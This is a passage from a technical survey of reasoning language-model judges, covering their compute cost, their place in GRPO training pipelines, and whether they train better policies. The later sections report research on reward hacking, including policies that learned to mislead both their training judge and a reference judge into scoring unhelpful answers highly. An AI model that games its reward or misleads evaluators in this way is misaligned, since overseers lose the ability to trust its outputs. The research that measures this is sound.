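Heimdall overtakes the scalar scorer at the budget where choosing well among 9 answers improves accuracy more than having 34 answers. That budget depends on how much the extra answers help. For this solver, Shi and Jin found that the majority vote on AIME 2025 levels off at 70%. If a vote levels off earlier, a reasoning judge overtakes it at a lower budget. If the solver writes short answers and the judge writes long checks, each check uses as much compute as more answers would, and the crossover moves to a higher budget.

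With a large budget of 256 answers and 64 checks of each, Heimdall reached 83.3% accuracy. By the FLOP figures above, this run used roughly 700 times the crossover budget. On four problems, only one of the 256 answers was correct, so a majority vote would have failed. Heimdall found the correct answer to one of the four. The gain was smaller when Heimdall checked answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because that solver already got most of the problems right.

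### Results with newer solvers

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) repeated part of the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The reasoning judges were smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The scalar scorer was the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Every method chose from eight answers. In the knockout tournaments, judges compared answers either overall or on five separate aspects, such as logical soundness. HMMT is a university-run mathematics competition for high-school students.

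| Method | Judge calls per problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 96.7 | 50.5 | 66.0 | 26.9 |
| Scalar scorer, best-of-N | 8 | 97.3 | 50.5 | 68.0 | 30.1 |
| Yes-or-no checks on five aspects | 40 | 96.7 | 50.5 | 78.0 | 36.6 |
| Tournament, overall comparison | 70 | 95.3 | 49.5 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Tournament, five aspects | 70 | 98.0 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 39.8 |

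Gemini had almost no room to improve on AIME. For GPT-5.2, the aspect tournament beat the vote by 13 to 17 points, far more than the scalar scorer did. The tournament with overall comparisons used as many calls but barely beat the scalar scorer, so the judge's instructions mattered more than the number of calls.

These figures are for equal numbers of answers, not equal compute. The compute used for 70 judge calls could have generated more answers for the vote. Guan and Du also used the scalar scores alone, which was the weakest way to use them in tests by Montgomery and colleagues.

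Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) did match the number of output tokens in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* Their system, built from Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models judge each step, and declines to answer if any step fails. It writes about 45,000 tokens per GPQA question, equivalent to eight and a half ordinary answers. They compared it with a vote among eight answers that also declined when agreement was low.

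Both methods answered 35% of the questions. The step checker was right 87.6% of the time and the vote 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +18 points, so the test doesn't show which is better. The comparison matches only output tokens, which favours the checker because it reads about 72,000 tokens per question. If input tokens counted too, the same budget would give the vote 19 answers.

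None of these studies repeats the full comparison with a stronger solver, equal compute and both kinds of judge, so the evidence for the crossover at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs still comes from one solver and 30 problems.

### From choosing answers to training on them

In training, the judge has to score every rollout, because GRPO learns from the poor answers as well as the best one. For open-ended prompts, the scores also have to work without a vote, because essays don't have a shared final answer to count. The small scalar scorer succeeded on AIME when its scores were combined with a vote, but the scores alone did worse than a vote.

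In best-of-N, a policy can also produce answers that its scorer overrates. As Montgomery and colleagues sampled more answers, best-of-N's accuracy soon stopped rising and sometimes fell.

Heimdall still takes more compute than the scalar scorer. For a group of 32 rollouts like the AIME solutions above, the 1.5B scorer would add 2% to the FLOPs of writing them, while having Heimdall check each rollout once would add 155%. Writing and judging the group would therefore take 2.5 times as many FLOPs with Heimdall as with the scalar scorer.

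## Throughput and delay when the judge runs inside training

A reasoning judge adds computation to every training step and can leave the GPUs that train the policy idle until its scores arrive. The length of the delay depends on when scoring starts, how the developer divides the hardware, and how long the slowest judgments take.

### One training step

A GRPO step samples rollouts for a batch of prompts, scores them, and then updates the policy's weights. The update has to wait until whole groups are scored, because GRPO compares each rollout's score with its group's average. In synchronous training, the next step begins only after the update, so every rollout comes from the newest version of the policy.

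If the stages follow one another and take S, J and U seconds, then

step time = S + J + U.

The judge can also score each rollout as soon as the policy has finished writing it, while the policy is still working on others. At best, this overlap hides the shorter of the two stages:

step time ≥ max(S, J) + U.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed both arrangements in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. In their system, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt before training. During training, a judge grades every rollout separately on each criterion and gives it an overall score, usually after reasoning. Small programs check simple requirements such as word counts. Each step has 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Sixteen Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100, train the policy, and another 16 run the judge.

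The table gives average times over the first 100 steps. The last column is an estimate that includes the judge's 16 GPUs and assumes that no other run uses them.

| Source of the reward | Sampling and scoring | Update and other work | Whole step | Added time | GPU time, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, no judge | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | – | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B judge, after sampling | 156 + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% | 3.6 |
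| Qwen3.5-35B judge, overlapped | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B judge, overlapped | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% | 2.2 |

The percentages measure only waiting time. Even the fast judge, which lengthens the step by 7.7%, doubles the GPU time because it uses as many GPUs as the training. The fast judge, Qwen3, is also less accurate, scoring 78.1 on RewardBench 2 with the full reward system, compared with 85.1 for the Qwen3.5 judge.

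Perfect overlap would have brought the Qwen3.5 step down to 407 seconds (247 + 160), but it took 449. The judge has nothing to score until the first rollouts are complete, and it still has to score the last ones after sampling ends. A fuller formula for the time until the last score arrives includes both effects:

time to last score ≥ max( r_first + N/μ, largest r_i + j_i ).

Here r_i is when rollout i finishes, j_i is how long its judgment takes, N is the number of rollouts, and μ is the number of judgments the judge's GPUs complete per second. The term r_first + N/μ applies when the judge has too little throughput, and r_i + j_i applies when a single judgment is late or slow.

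The Qwen3.5 judge probably lacked throughput. It needed 247 seconds to judge a whole batch, which is consistent with the 291-second total if rollouts began arriving in large numbers after about 44 seconds. The Qwen3 judge added only 25 seconds to the sampling time, which looks more like the latency of the last few judgments. More copies of the judge would therefore speed up the Qwen3.5 run but do little for the Qwen3 run.

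### Why the slowest judgments set the delay

In this invented example, four rollouts go to a judge that starts on each one immediately.

| Rollout | Complete after | Judgment takes | Score ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 20 s | 60 s |
| B | 60 s | 110 s | 170 s |
| C | 100 s | 15 s | 115 s |
| D | 150 s | 10 s | 160 s |

Sampling ends after 150 seconds, but the update has to wait until 170 seconds for rollout B's score. Judging A and C twice as fast would not shorten the wait. Judging B in 20 seconds would let the update start at 160 seconds, when D's score arrives.

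Large batches make such delays common. Suppose one judgment in 1,000 runs to the length limit. A step with 1,024 judgments then has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A tighter limit on the analysis can therefore shorten steps even if it hardly changes the average length.

The policy's own slow rollouts cause the same problem, since the judge can't score an unfinished answer. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, trained a 14B policy and found that three quarters of its answers had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the limit of 16,000. Their system starts 25% more prompts than a step needs, with 25% more answers to each, and keeps those that finish first. It queues the prompts with slow answers and later runs them together in a separate long step. This shortens most steps without dropping the difficult prompts from training. For the 14B policy, it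 made training 1.48 times as fast.

A scalar scorer can avoid most of the remaining wait by reading each answer while the policy is still writing it. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) passes the text to the reward model in chunks of a few hundred tokens, so only the last chunk is left to read when the answer is complete. A reasoning judge could read in the same way, but it would still have to write its analysis afterwards. In the worked example of an 8B judge, reading took 0.07 of the 4.9 seconds, so reading early would save less than 2% of the judge's time.

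OPPO as a whole made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast, but it combines early reading by the reward model with carrying unfinished answers over to the next step. The largest speedup was on grade-school math problems, where training used rules instead of a reward model, so early reading cannot explain that result.

Developers can also avoid idling during slow judging by training on older rollouts until new scores arrive. The policy then learns from answers that an earlier version of it wrote. In a test by Yan and colleagues, a lag of five steps slowed learning and lowered final quality. This is one reason OPPO and RollPacker limit how far training may run ahead.

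### Idle GPUs

Many systems reserve some GPUs for the judge so that scoring can overlap with sampling. According to Gao and colleagues, a typical share is 25%. They found that a GPU reserved for a 7B judge used on average only 22.6% of its processing units, because rollouts arrived a few at a time and the judge worked in small batches. Decoding leaves arithmetic units idle even on a busy GPU, so this figure somewhat exaggerates the waste.

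Their timings suggest that a quarter of the GPUs is too many for this judge. With the 14B policy on 32 H800s, the stages took the following shares of each step:

| Task | Sampling | Computing rewards | Update | How the reward is computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% | rules |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% | running the program |
| Judged answers | 71% | 7% | 22% | 7B language model |

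Only the 7% in the last row is time spent on judging. The 13% for code is time spent running the policy's programs. *RollPacker* also reports nearly 22% for the reward stage once sampling is faster, but this too is for code, where about 5% of prompts produced programs that ran until a 30-second time limit.

The judge takes a much smaller share of the training step in RollPacker than in Weng and colleagues' system, where scoring took 44% of the step when it ran after sampling. Their judge reasons about one criterion after another, while RollPacker's is an ordinary instruction-following model. RollPacker's policy also writes some very long answers, which lengthens sampling and so lowers the judge's share.

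A simple calculation shows when reserving GPUs is worthwhile. Suppose all GPUs first take turns at every stage, and judging takes a share q of the step. The developer then reserves a share φ of the GPUs for the judge. The remaining GPUs have to do all the sampling and updating, so the new step takes at least

(1 − q) / (1 − φ)

times as long as the old one, even if the overlap hides all of the judging. The step becomes shorter only if q is greater than φ. With q = 7% and φ = 25%, it becomes 24% longer. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a few long answers determine much of the sampling time and extra GPUs do not speed those up.

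*StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loss when training video generators with judges that examine a video's frames and reason at length before scoring it. With two of six GPUs reserved for the judge, training throughput was 20 to 29% lower than when all six alternated between judging and the other training work, so each step took 25 to 41% longer.

In a trace of one of these runs, the two judge GPUs were busy for 36% of the step and then idle while the other four updated the policy. Those four waited for the last scores during 13% of the step. Together, the idle periods wasted 30% of all GPU time. From these figures, judging made up only about 17% of the work, although it had a third of the GPUs. The formula predicts a step at least 24% longer, and the measured step was about 28% longer.

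Video models take nearly the same time for every sample, so these runs had no long tail of slow rollouts. The percentages would differ for text policies, but those would also lose throughput, because GPUs used only for judging are unavailable for sampling and updating, which usually take up most of the step.

RollPacker fills the idle time by putting the judge and the policy on the same GPUs and using an Nvidia feature that lets two programs run on one GPU at once. To save GPU memory, it keeps at least half of the judge's weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU layer by layer as the judge runs. Training steps were up to 1.25 times as fast with this feature as when the judge and the policy shared the GPUs without it.

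StageBreaker starts the update before the scores arrive. In GRPO, a rollout's score affects its gradient only as a multiplier, so the GPUs can compute the rest of the gradient first and multiply later. But GRPO also ignores changes that would move the policy too far in one step, and which ones it ignores depends on whether the rollout scored above or below its group's average. StageBreaker therefore stores one version of the gradient for each case.

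StageBreaker also moves some of the sampling and updating to the judge's GPUs and avoids computing part of the update twice. In the traced run, the judge's GPUs were busy 84% of the time instead of 36%. Across the main tests, it was 1.62 to 1.76 times as fast as the version with reserved GPUs and 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as the version in which all GPUs took turns.

Storing the gradients takes little memory in these experiments because the researchers train only a small set of added weights. If they trained all the weights of an 8B text policy, each stored gradient would take about 16 GB, and a step may have hundreds of rollouts. StageBreaker's early update would therefore be hard to use in such a run, though sharing GPUs would still be possible.

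### One reward service for several runs

A single training run needs its judge only part of the time, so several runs can share one. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared service for computing rewards. In the run they analysed, no requests arrived during about half of each step, because the policy was updating or had just begun to sample.

DistRS makes use of the fact that a run cannot continue until it has every score in a batch. Only the request that would finish last has to start at once. All the others can wait in a queue, as long as they finish before it does. The service plans its capacity in four steps:

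1. It records when requests arrived in the previous batch and how long each took.
2. It simulates the next batch with different numbers of workers and picks the smallest number that delays the batch by no more than a few seconds.
3. It adds workers if a queued request could delay the batch by running until its time limit.
4. When several runs compete for workers, it serves the batch that should finish first.

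The reserve for slow requests matters because nobody can predict which ones will be slow. In a test with one run, planning from past batches alone delayed each batch by 14.3 seconds on average. Allowing for time limits reduced the delay to 2.1 seconds and needed slightly more GPUs.

With six runs, the service used 3.79 times less GPU time than six separate services that never let a request wait. The average extra delay was 0.62 seconds in steps of more than 600 seconds. The six runs replayed the same recorded workload with staggered start times, so their busy periods fell at different times. This makes sharing easier than if they had all sent requests at once.

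The team tested DistRS on compiling and running code for graphics processors, not on running a language model as a judge. Each worker handled one program at a time. Sharing might save even more with a reasoning judge, since requests from several runs would fill larger batches. But the runs would have to use the same judge, or the service would have to keep several models in memory.

### Half of 7,680 GPU-hours

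*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the hardware and time used for complete training runs with a reasoning judge. The researchers trained policies with 4B to 8B parameters on 32 Nvidia A100s and ran the judge, which had 4B or 8B parameters, on another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time per step | 6 minutes |
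| GPU-hours for the whole run | 7,680 |
| GPU-hours reserved for the judge | 3,840 |
| GPU-hours to train the judge beforehand (estimate) | 800–1,520 |

The last row combines two stages. The judge first learned to imitate the analyses of a larger model, which took 20 to 30 hours on eight GPUs. It then went through 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, which took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. A developer can train the judge once and use it in several runs, but each run needs 3,840 GPU-hours of judging.

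The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of analysis per judgment. The team also trained versions that wrote 200 and 43 tokens and needed far fewer GPUs. Those versions agreed less often with the large model used as the standard, and the policies trained with them were weaker.

### Comparing rollouts in pairs

All these figures are for a pointwise judge, which makes one call per rollout. A pairwise judge that compares every pair of rollouts in a group of G needs G(G − 1)/2 calls, or G(G − 1) if it judges each pair in both orders. A group of eight therefore needs 28 or 56 calls instead of 8.

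The same researchers trained a policy with a pairwise judge, rewarding each rollout by its share of wins against the other seven. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take 30 days and 46,000 GPU-hours, and they did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

The sixfold slowdown suggests that the judge compared each pair in both orders. Using one order takes 28 calls, 3.5 times as many as pointwise judging, so each comparison would have to take at least 1.7 times as long as a pointwise judgment to cause that slowdown. Using both orders takes 56 calls, seven times as many. If each call took as long as a pointwise judgment, judging would have to have taken up five sixths of the original step time. In that case, the 32 judge GPUs were busy for most of the pointwise run, unlike those in *RollPacker* and *StageBreaker*.

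Pairwise judging is also harder to overlap with sampling, because a comparison cannot start until both answers are complete. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons. Six of these become possible only when the seventh rollout finishes, and seven more when the eighth does, so nearly half have to wait until sampling is almost over.

Several schemes need fewer calls. The table gives the number of calls when the judge sees each pair in one order. Using both orders doubles the calls for every scheme except pointwise scoring. "Rounds" is the number of judgments that must run one after another, which sets the minimum delay even with unlimited GPUs.

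| Scheme | Calls for 8 rollouts | Calls for 16 rollouts | Rounds for 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Comparison with a fixed reference answer | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Three opponents for each rollout | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Sorting by repeated merging, worst case | 17 | 49 | 11 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 | 1 |

A fixed reference answer is as cheap as pointwise scoring, apart from the extra text to read, and the judge can start on each rollout as soon as it is complete. The weakness is that a win or a loss says little about how good an answer is. If all eight rollouts beat the reference, they all receive the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. If each rollout wins independently with probability p, the chance that all eight results are the same is

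p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

This is below 1% when the policy and the reference are equally good, but 43% when the policy wins nine times out of ten. The reference therefore has to improve along with the policy. Training with the pairwise judge used a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, only to measure progress.

A knockout needs even fewer calls, but the four rollouts that lose in the first round would all receive the same reward, even though one of them may be the second-best answer. Sorting gives a complete ranking with 17 calls or fewer if the judge's verdicts are consistent. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking depends on which pairs the sort compares. The sort's 11 rounds would also take about 54 seconds at the 4.9 seconds per judgment estimated earlier for an 8B judge.

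Comparing each rollout with three others avoids long chains of judgments and still separates the group into up to four levels, from no wins to three. Eight rollouts need 12 calls, and the number of calls grows in proportion to group size. However, the reward is noisier because a rollout may, by chance, be compared with three strong rollouts or three weak ones.

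## Whether a costlier judge trains a better policy

A reasoning judge can take up half the hardware of a training run, which is justified only if it trains a better policy than a judge that uses less compute. In several experiments the more accurate judge trained the weaker policy, so benchmark accuracy alone is not enough to show which judge will train the better one.

### Accuracy and value in training

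A judge that scores higher on a benchmark can train a worse policy. Chen and colleagues, who built the RIGHTDIFF judge, trained copies of one 7B policy on preferences from different judges. The scalar scorer ArmoRM gets 90.4% on RewardBench and the 8B RIGHTDIFF judge gets 86.1%, but the policy trained with RIGHTDIFF had an average win rate of 48.7% on two chat benchmarks, against 42.2% for the one trained with ArmoRM. On RM-Bench, RIGHTDIFF scores higher than ArmoRM (76.1% against 67.7%), so which judge looked better would have depended on the benchmark a developer chose.

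Part of the gap arises because benchmark answers come from a fixed set of models. In training, the judge scores only the policy's own answers, which change as the policy learns.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance, which is the variance of a judge's rewards over the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). Cutting V to a thousandth of its value therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

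In an idealised model of training, a policy can provably improve far more slowly with a perfectly accurate judge than with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate judge can still work well if it scores one excellent answer far above the rest, even if it ranks the rest in reverse order. A judge may also give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best judge for one policy may not be the best for another.

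GRPO's normalisation offsets differences in scale, but it cannot create a signal when every rollout in a group gets the same score.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. Its accuracy scores are a good guide to best-of-N selection, while high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. It advises developers to adopt the training recipe of a high-ranking model rather than the model itself.

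### How a policy finds its judge's errors

A benchmark samples a judge's errors at random, but training steers the policy toward them, because any kind of answer that the judge overrates earns extra reward and the policy learns to write more of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy earns high rewards from its judge without getting better by the standard the judge is meant to apply.

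A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge wrongly rewards, scoring these answers Δ higher than all others.

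| Δ/λ | Share of flawed answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

In a benchmark made of random pairs of the original answers, 0.2% of the pairs would contain the flaw, so the judge could get all of them wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. But a training step with 1,000 rollouts would include one flawed answer on average, and GRPO would reinforce it.

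Reasoning should help if it leads the judge to make fewer such errors. But a reasoning judge still makes some, and a long training run gives the policy many chances to encounter them.

### Qwen3 judges trained to imitate a larger model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with policies trained for up to 1,200 steps. Instead of human raters, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard. All the judges learned from its scores, and it also graded the finished policies, so no judge had the advantage of a better source. The experiment had four steps:

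1. The standard judge, reasoning at its highest effort, gave about 164,000 answers a score from 0 to 9.
2. Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7B to 14B parameters, learned only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8B, first imitated the standard judge's written analyses and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the square of the error.
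3. The judges trained policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each rollout's reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which separates answers more finely than a whole number.
4. As training went on, both the judge in use and the standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they were trained with, while their scores from the standard judge rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

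Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving by the standard judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually got worse, though they peaked higher and fell less than those trained with the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

The next table shows these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the standard judge on 738 test answers. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

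| Judge | Writes an analysis | Agreement | Policies, as scored by the standard judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | no | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, with a rubric for each prompt | no | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | yes | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | yes | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, imitation first | yes | 85.9 | kept improving |
| 8B, imitation first | yes | 89.3 | kept improving |

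A judge's agreement score poorly predicts the policy outcome in the last column. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still ended in reward hacking. The two 4B reasoning judges both wrote analyses and differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated the standard judge's analyses trained policies that kept improving.

The researchers also trained 8B reasoning judges on shorter analyses, which the standard judge generated at lower effort settings. The table's FLOPs and times are estimates for an 8B judge that reads 1,000 tokens and handles one judgment at a time on an H100.

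| Reasoning effort | Tokens of analysis | Agreement | Trillion FLOPs | Seconds | Policies, as scored by the standard judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 17 | 0.3 | most severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 19 | 1.0 | stronger, especially from Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 32 | 4.8 | strongest on average |

Raising the judge's effort from low to high nearly doubles the arithmetic and takes about 19 times as long. Judges that wrote longer analyses trained better policies, but the low-effort judge also had less training data (125,000 examples, against about 165,000 for each of the other two), which may partly explain its weaker result.

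### A small reasoning judge against a large non-reasoning one

The 4B reasoning judge agreed less with the standard judge than the 14B judge with rubrics did (85.9 versus 89.7), but policies trained with the 4B judge scored higher with the standard judge. The 4B judge probably also needs fewer FLOPs. If both judges read 1,000 tokens and the 4B judge writes another 1,000, then at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the 4B judge needs 16 trillion FLOPs per judgment and the 14B judge needs 28 trillion. The 4B judge would have to write 2,500 tokens to use as many FLOPs as the 14B judge.

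This calculation rounds up the 8B judge's average output length and applies it to the 4B judge, which may write more or less. It leaves out attention, the training of the judges, and the rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b has to write and the 14B judge has to read. Although the 4B judge uses fewer FLOPs, it would take more than 25 times as long as the 14B judge on an H100 that handles one judgment at a time, at about 2.4 seconds compared with less than 0.1.

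### High scores for misleading answers

The highest-scoring policies had not learned to write better answers. In the roughly 100 Llama policy answers the researchers checked, the policy consistently misled the standard judge into giving high scores to answers that did not do what the user had asked. Several revisions of the judge's instructions, some aimed at this behaviour, did not solve the problem.

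The answers also misled a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge also gave misleading answers, and scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

The rising scores are therefore not evidence that reasoning judges train more useful policies. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges got undeservedly high scores from their own judge but not from the standard judge, so the failure showed up in the scores. The Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge got undeservedly high scores from both, and the researchers discovered this only by reading its answers. Using a reasoning judge can thus make reward hacking harder to notice.

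The reason may be that a judge trained on the standard judge's analyses also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits one judge also exploits the other. This would explain why the 4B and 8B judges trained without those analyses produced policies that the standard judge scored low. The experiment doesn't test this explanation or show whether the slow gains in the first several hundred steps were real improvements.

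The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. When reasoning judges were trained on the standard judge's analyses, their rewards tracked the standard judge's scores for much longer, even when those scores were wrong.

### The opposite result in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a single-token verdict. On short stories, the judges that wrote no analysis usually did better. The standard was a 32B Qwen3 model that also wrote no analysis. It was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Both kinds of judge were smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, that learned from its verdicts. The reasoning judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

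The researchers trained the policies with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them twice, once in each order. If the judge picked different stories, the system discarded the pair. Otherwise, training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The standard judge then compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

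The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Even so, the single-token judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the single-token judge in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
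| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. In a fit to these runs, doubling the size of a single-token judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, so leaving out the analysis helped nearly as much as doubling the judge's size, and it saved compute. The intervals account only for random variation in the recorded comparisons and would be wider if they also included differences between repeated training runs.

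Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, ending an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others. The largest policy, an 8B model trained with a 4B reasoning judge, peaked after about 130 of roughly 460 steps.

Training the judge for longer did not always help the policy either. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 300 steps was the most accurate, at 82.3%, but the one saved after 250 steps trained a better policy despite an accuracy of 79.2%.

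The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In each, the judges that worked like the standard did better, which meant reasoning judges when the standard reasoned and single-token judges when it did not. The story judges also learned to reason only through reinforcement learning on verdicts, and judges trained that way led to reward hacking in the gpt-oss-120b experiment too. The story runs were also shorter, and stopped before the point where scores in the other study began to climb quickly.

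The lead in Elo may not reflect better stories. The researchers had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best outputs for 40 prompts in each of two settings. With 4B judges, the Elo gap implies that the single-token judge's policy should win about 69% of the time, but it won 17 of 40. With 14B judges, the gap implies about 82%, but the policy won 25 of 40. The combined win rate was 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%, so the check found no clear winner. Also, with 4B judges, 94% of the stories from the single-token judge's policy at its peak began with the same line.

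### Short analyses against long ones

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared judges trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the same human preferences. Some wrote short analyses and took four votes per comparison, while others wrote one long analysis. GPT-4 then compared the policies trained with these judges against a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The token counts in the table are estimates based on how much each judge wrote on HelpSteer3.

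| Judge used in training | Tokens per comparison | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 31.1 | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| Scalar scorer | none | 33.1 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Short analyses learned from people, four votes | 400 | 40.3 | 31.9 | 1.06 |
| Short analyses learned from a model, four votes | 1,600 | 41.1 | 31.7 | 1.05 |
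| Long analysis, picks a winner | 1,100 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 1.24 |
| Long analysis, grades the difference | 1,300 | 42.7 | 31.9 | 1.12 |

Long reasoning raised the win rate by up to 7 points before correction for length, but the policy with that gain wrote answers 24% longer than at the start of training. After the correction, all four generative judges trained equally good policies, even though one used about 400 tokens per comparison and others used 1,100 or more. On RM-Bench, though, the long-reasoning judge that picks a winner had led both short-analysis judges by about 7 points, even when the short-analysis judges took 16 votes per comparison.

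Hong and colleagues suggest that the training prompts were too easy for long reasoning to matter. On test pairs from the same source, the long-reasoning judges were right 65.0% of the time and the short-reasoning ones 64.4%. The policy trained with the scalar scorer trails by about 4 points after the correction, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of written analysis, because the scalar scorer gave each answer its own reward while the other judges supplied pairwise preferences to a new training method.

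In the RIGHTDIFF experiment, the policy trained with a Skywork scalar scorer averaged 47.1%, the same as the policy trained with the 4B RIGHTDIFF judge and 1.6 points below the one trained with the 8B judge. The judges labelled a fixed set of answers before training began, so the policies could not be rewarded for new answers that their judge overrated. Labelling in advance also lowers the cost of reasoning, because the judge runs only once and no GPU sits idle during training until it finishes.

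### Results measured by labels and by people

Language models gave all the policy scores so far. *SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy against fixed labels, so the policy could not raise its score by persuading a judge. It was trained to decide, reasoning in five steps, how well a product matches a search at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Ordinary GRPO reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the relevance grades) of 77.04. Adding a scalar reward model raised this to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66.

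The gains are thus 0.27 points and, for the generative model, 0.62 points. The difference of 0.35 points is about the size of the sampling error to expect for a single score on 13,000 examples, so repeated training runs would be needed to establish it. Jiao and colleagues put the total cost of training with their stepwise reward method at about 1.5 times that of standard methods. In their study, human raters preferred the new system's search results to the existing system's for all four types of query, but they did not compare them with results from a system trained on scalar rewards.

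In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) had people rate policies trained with each kind of judge. The policies were 7B models trained with GRPO to write Chinese greetings, for New Year or for a friend's new car. One reward came from a scalar scorer trained on preference pairs, and the other from a large language model that used written principles to mark each greeting as good or bad. The table shows the share of greetings that human experts rated as excellent.

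| Training | Common greetings | Less common greetings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then scalar scorer | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then language-model judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Language-model judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

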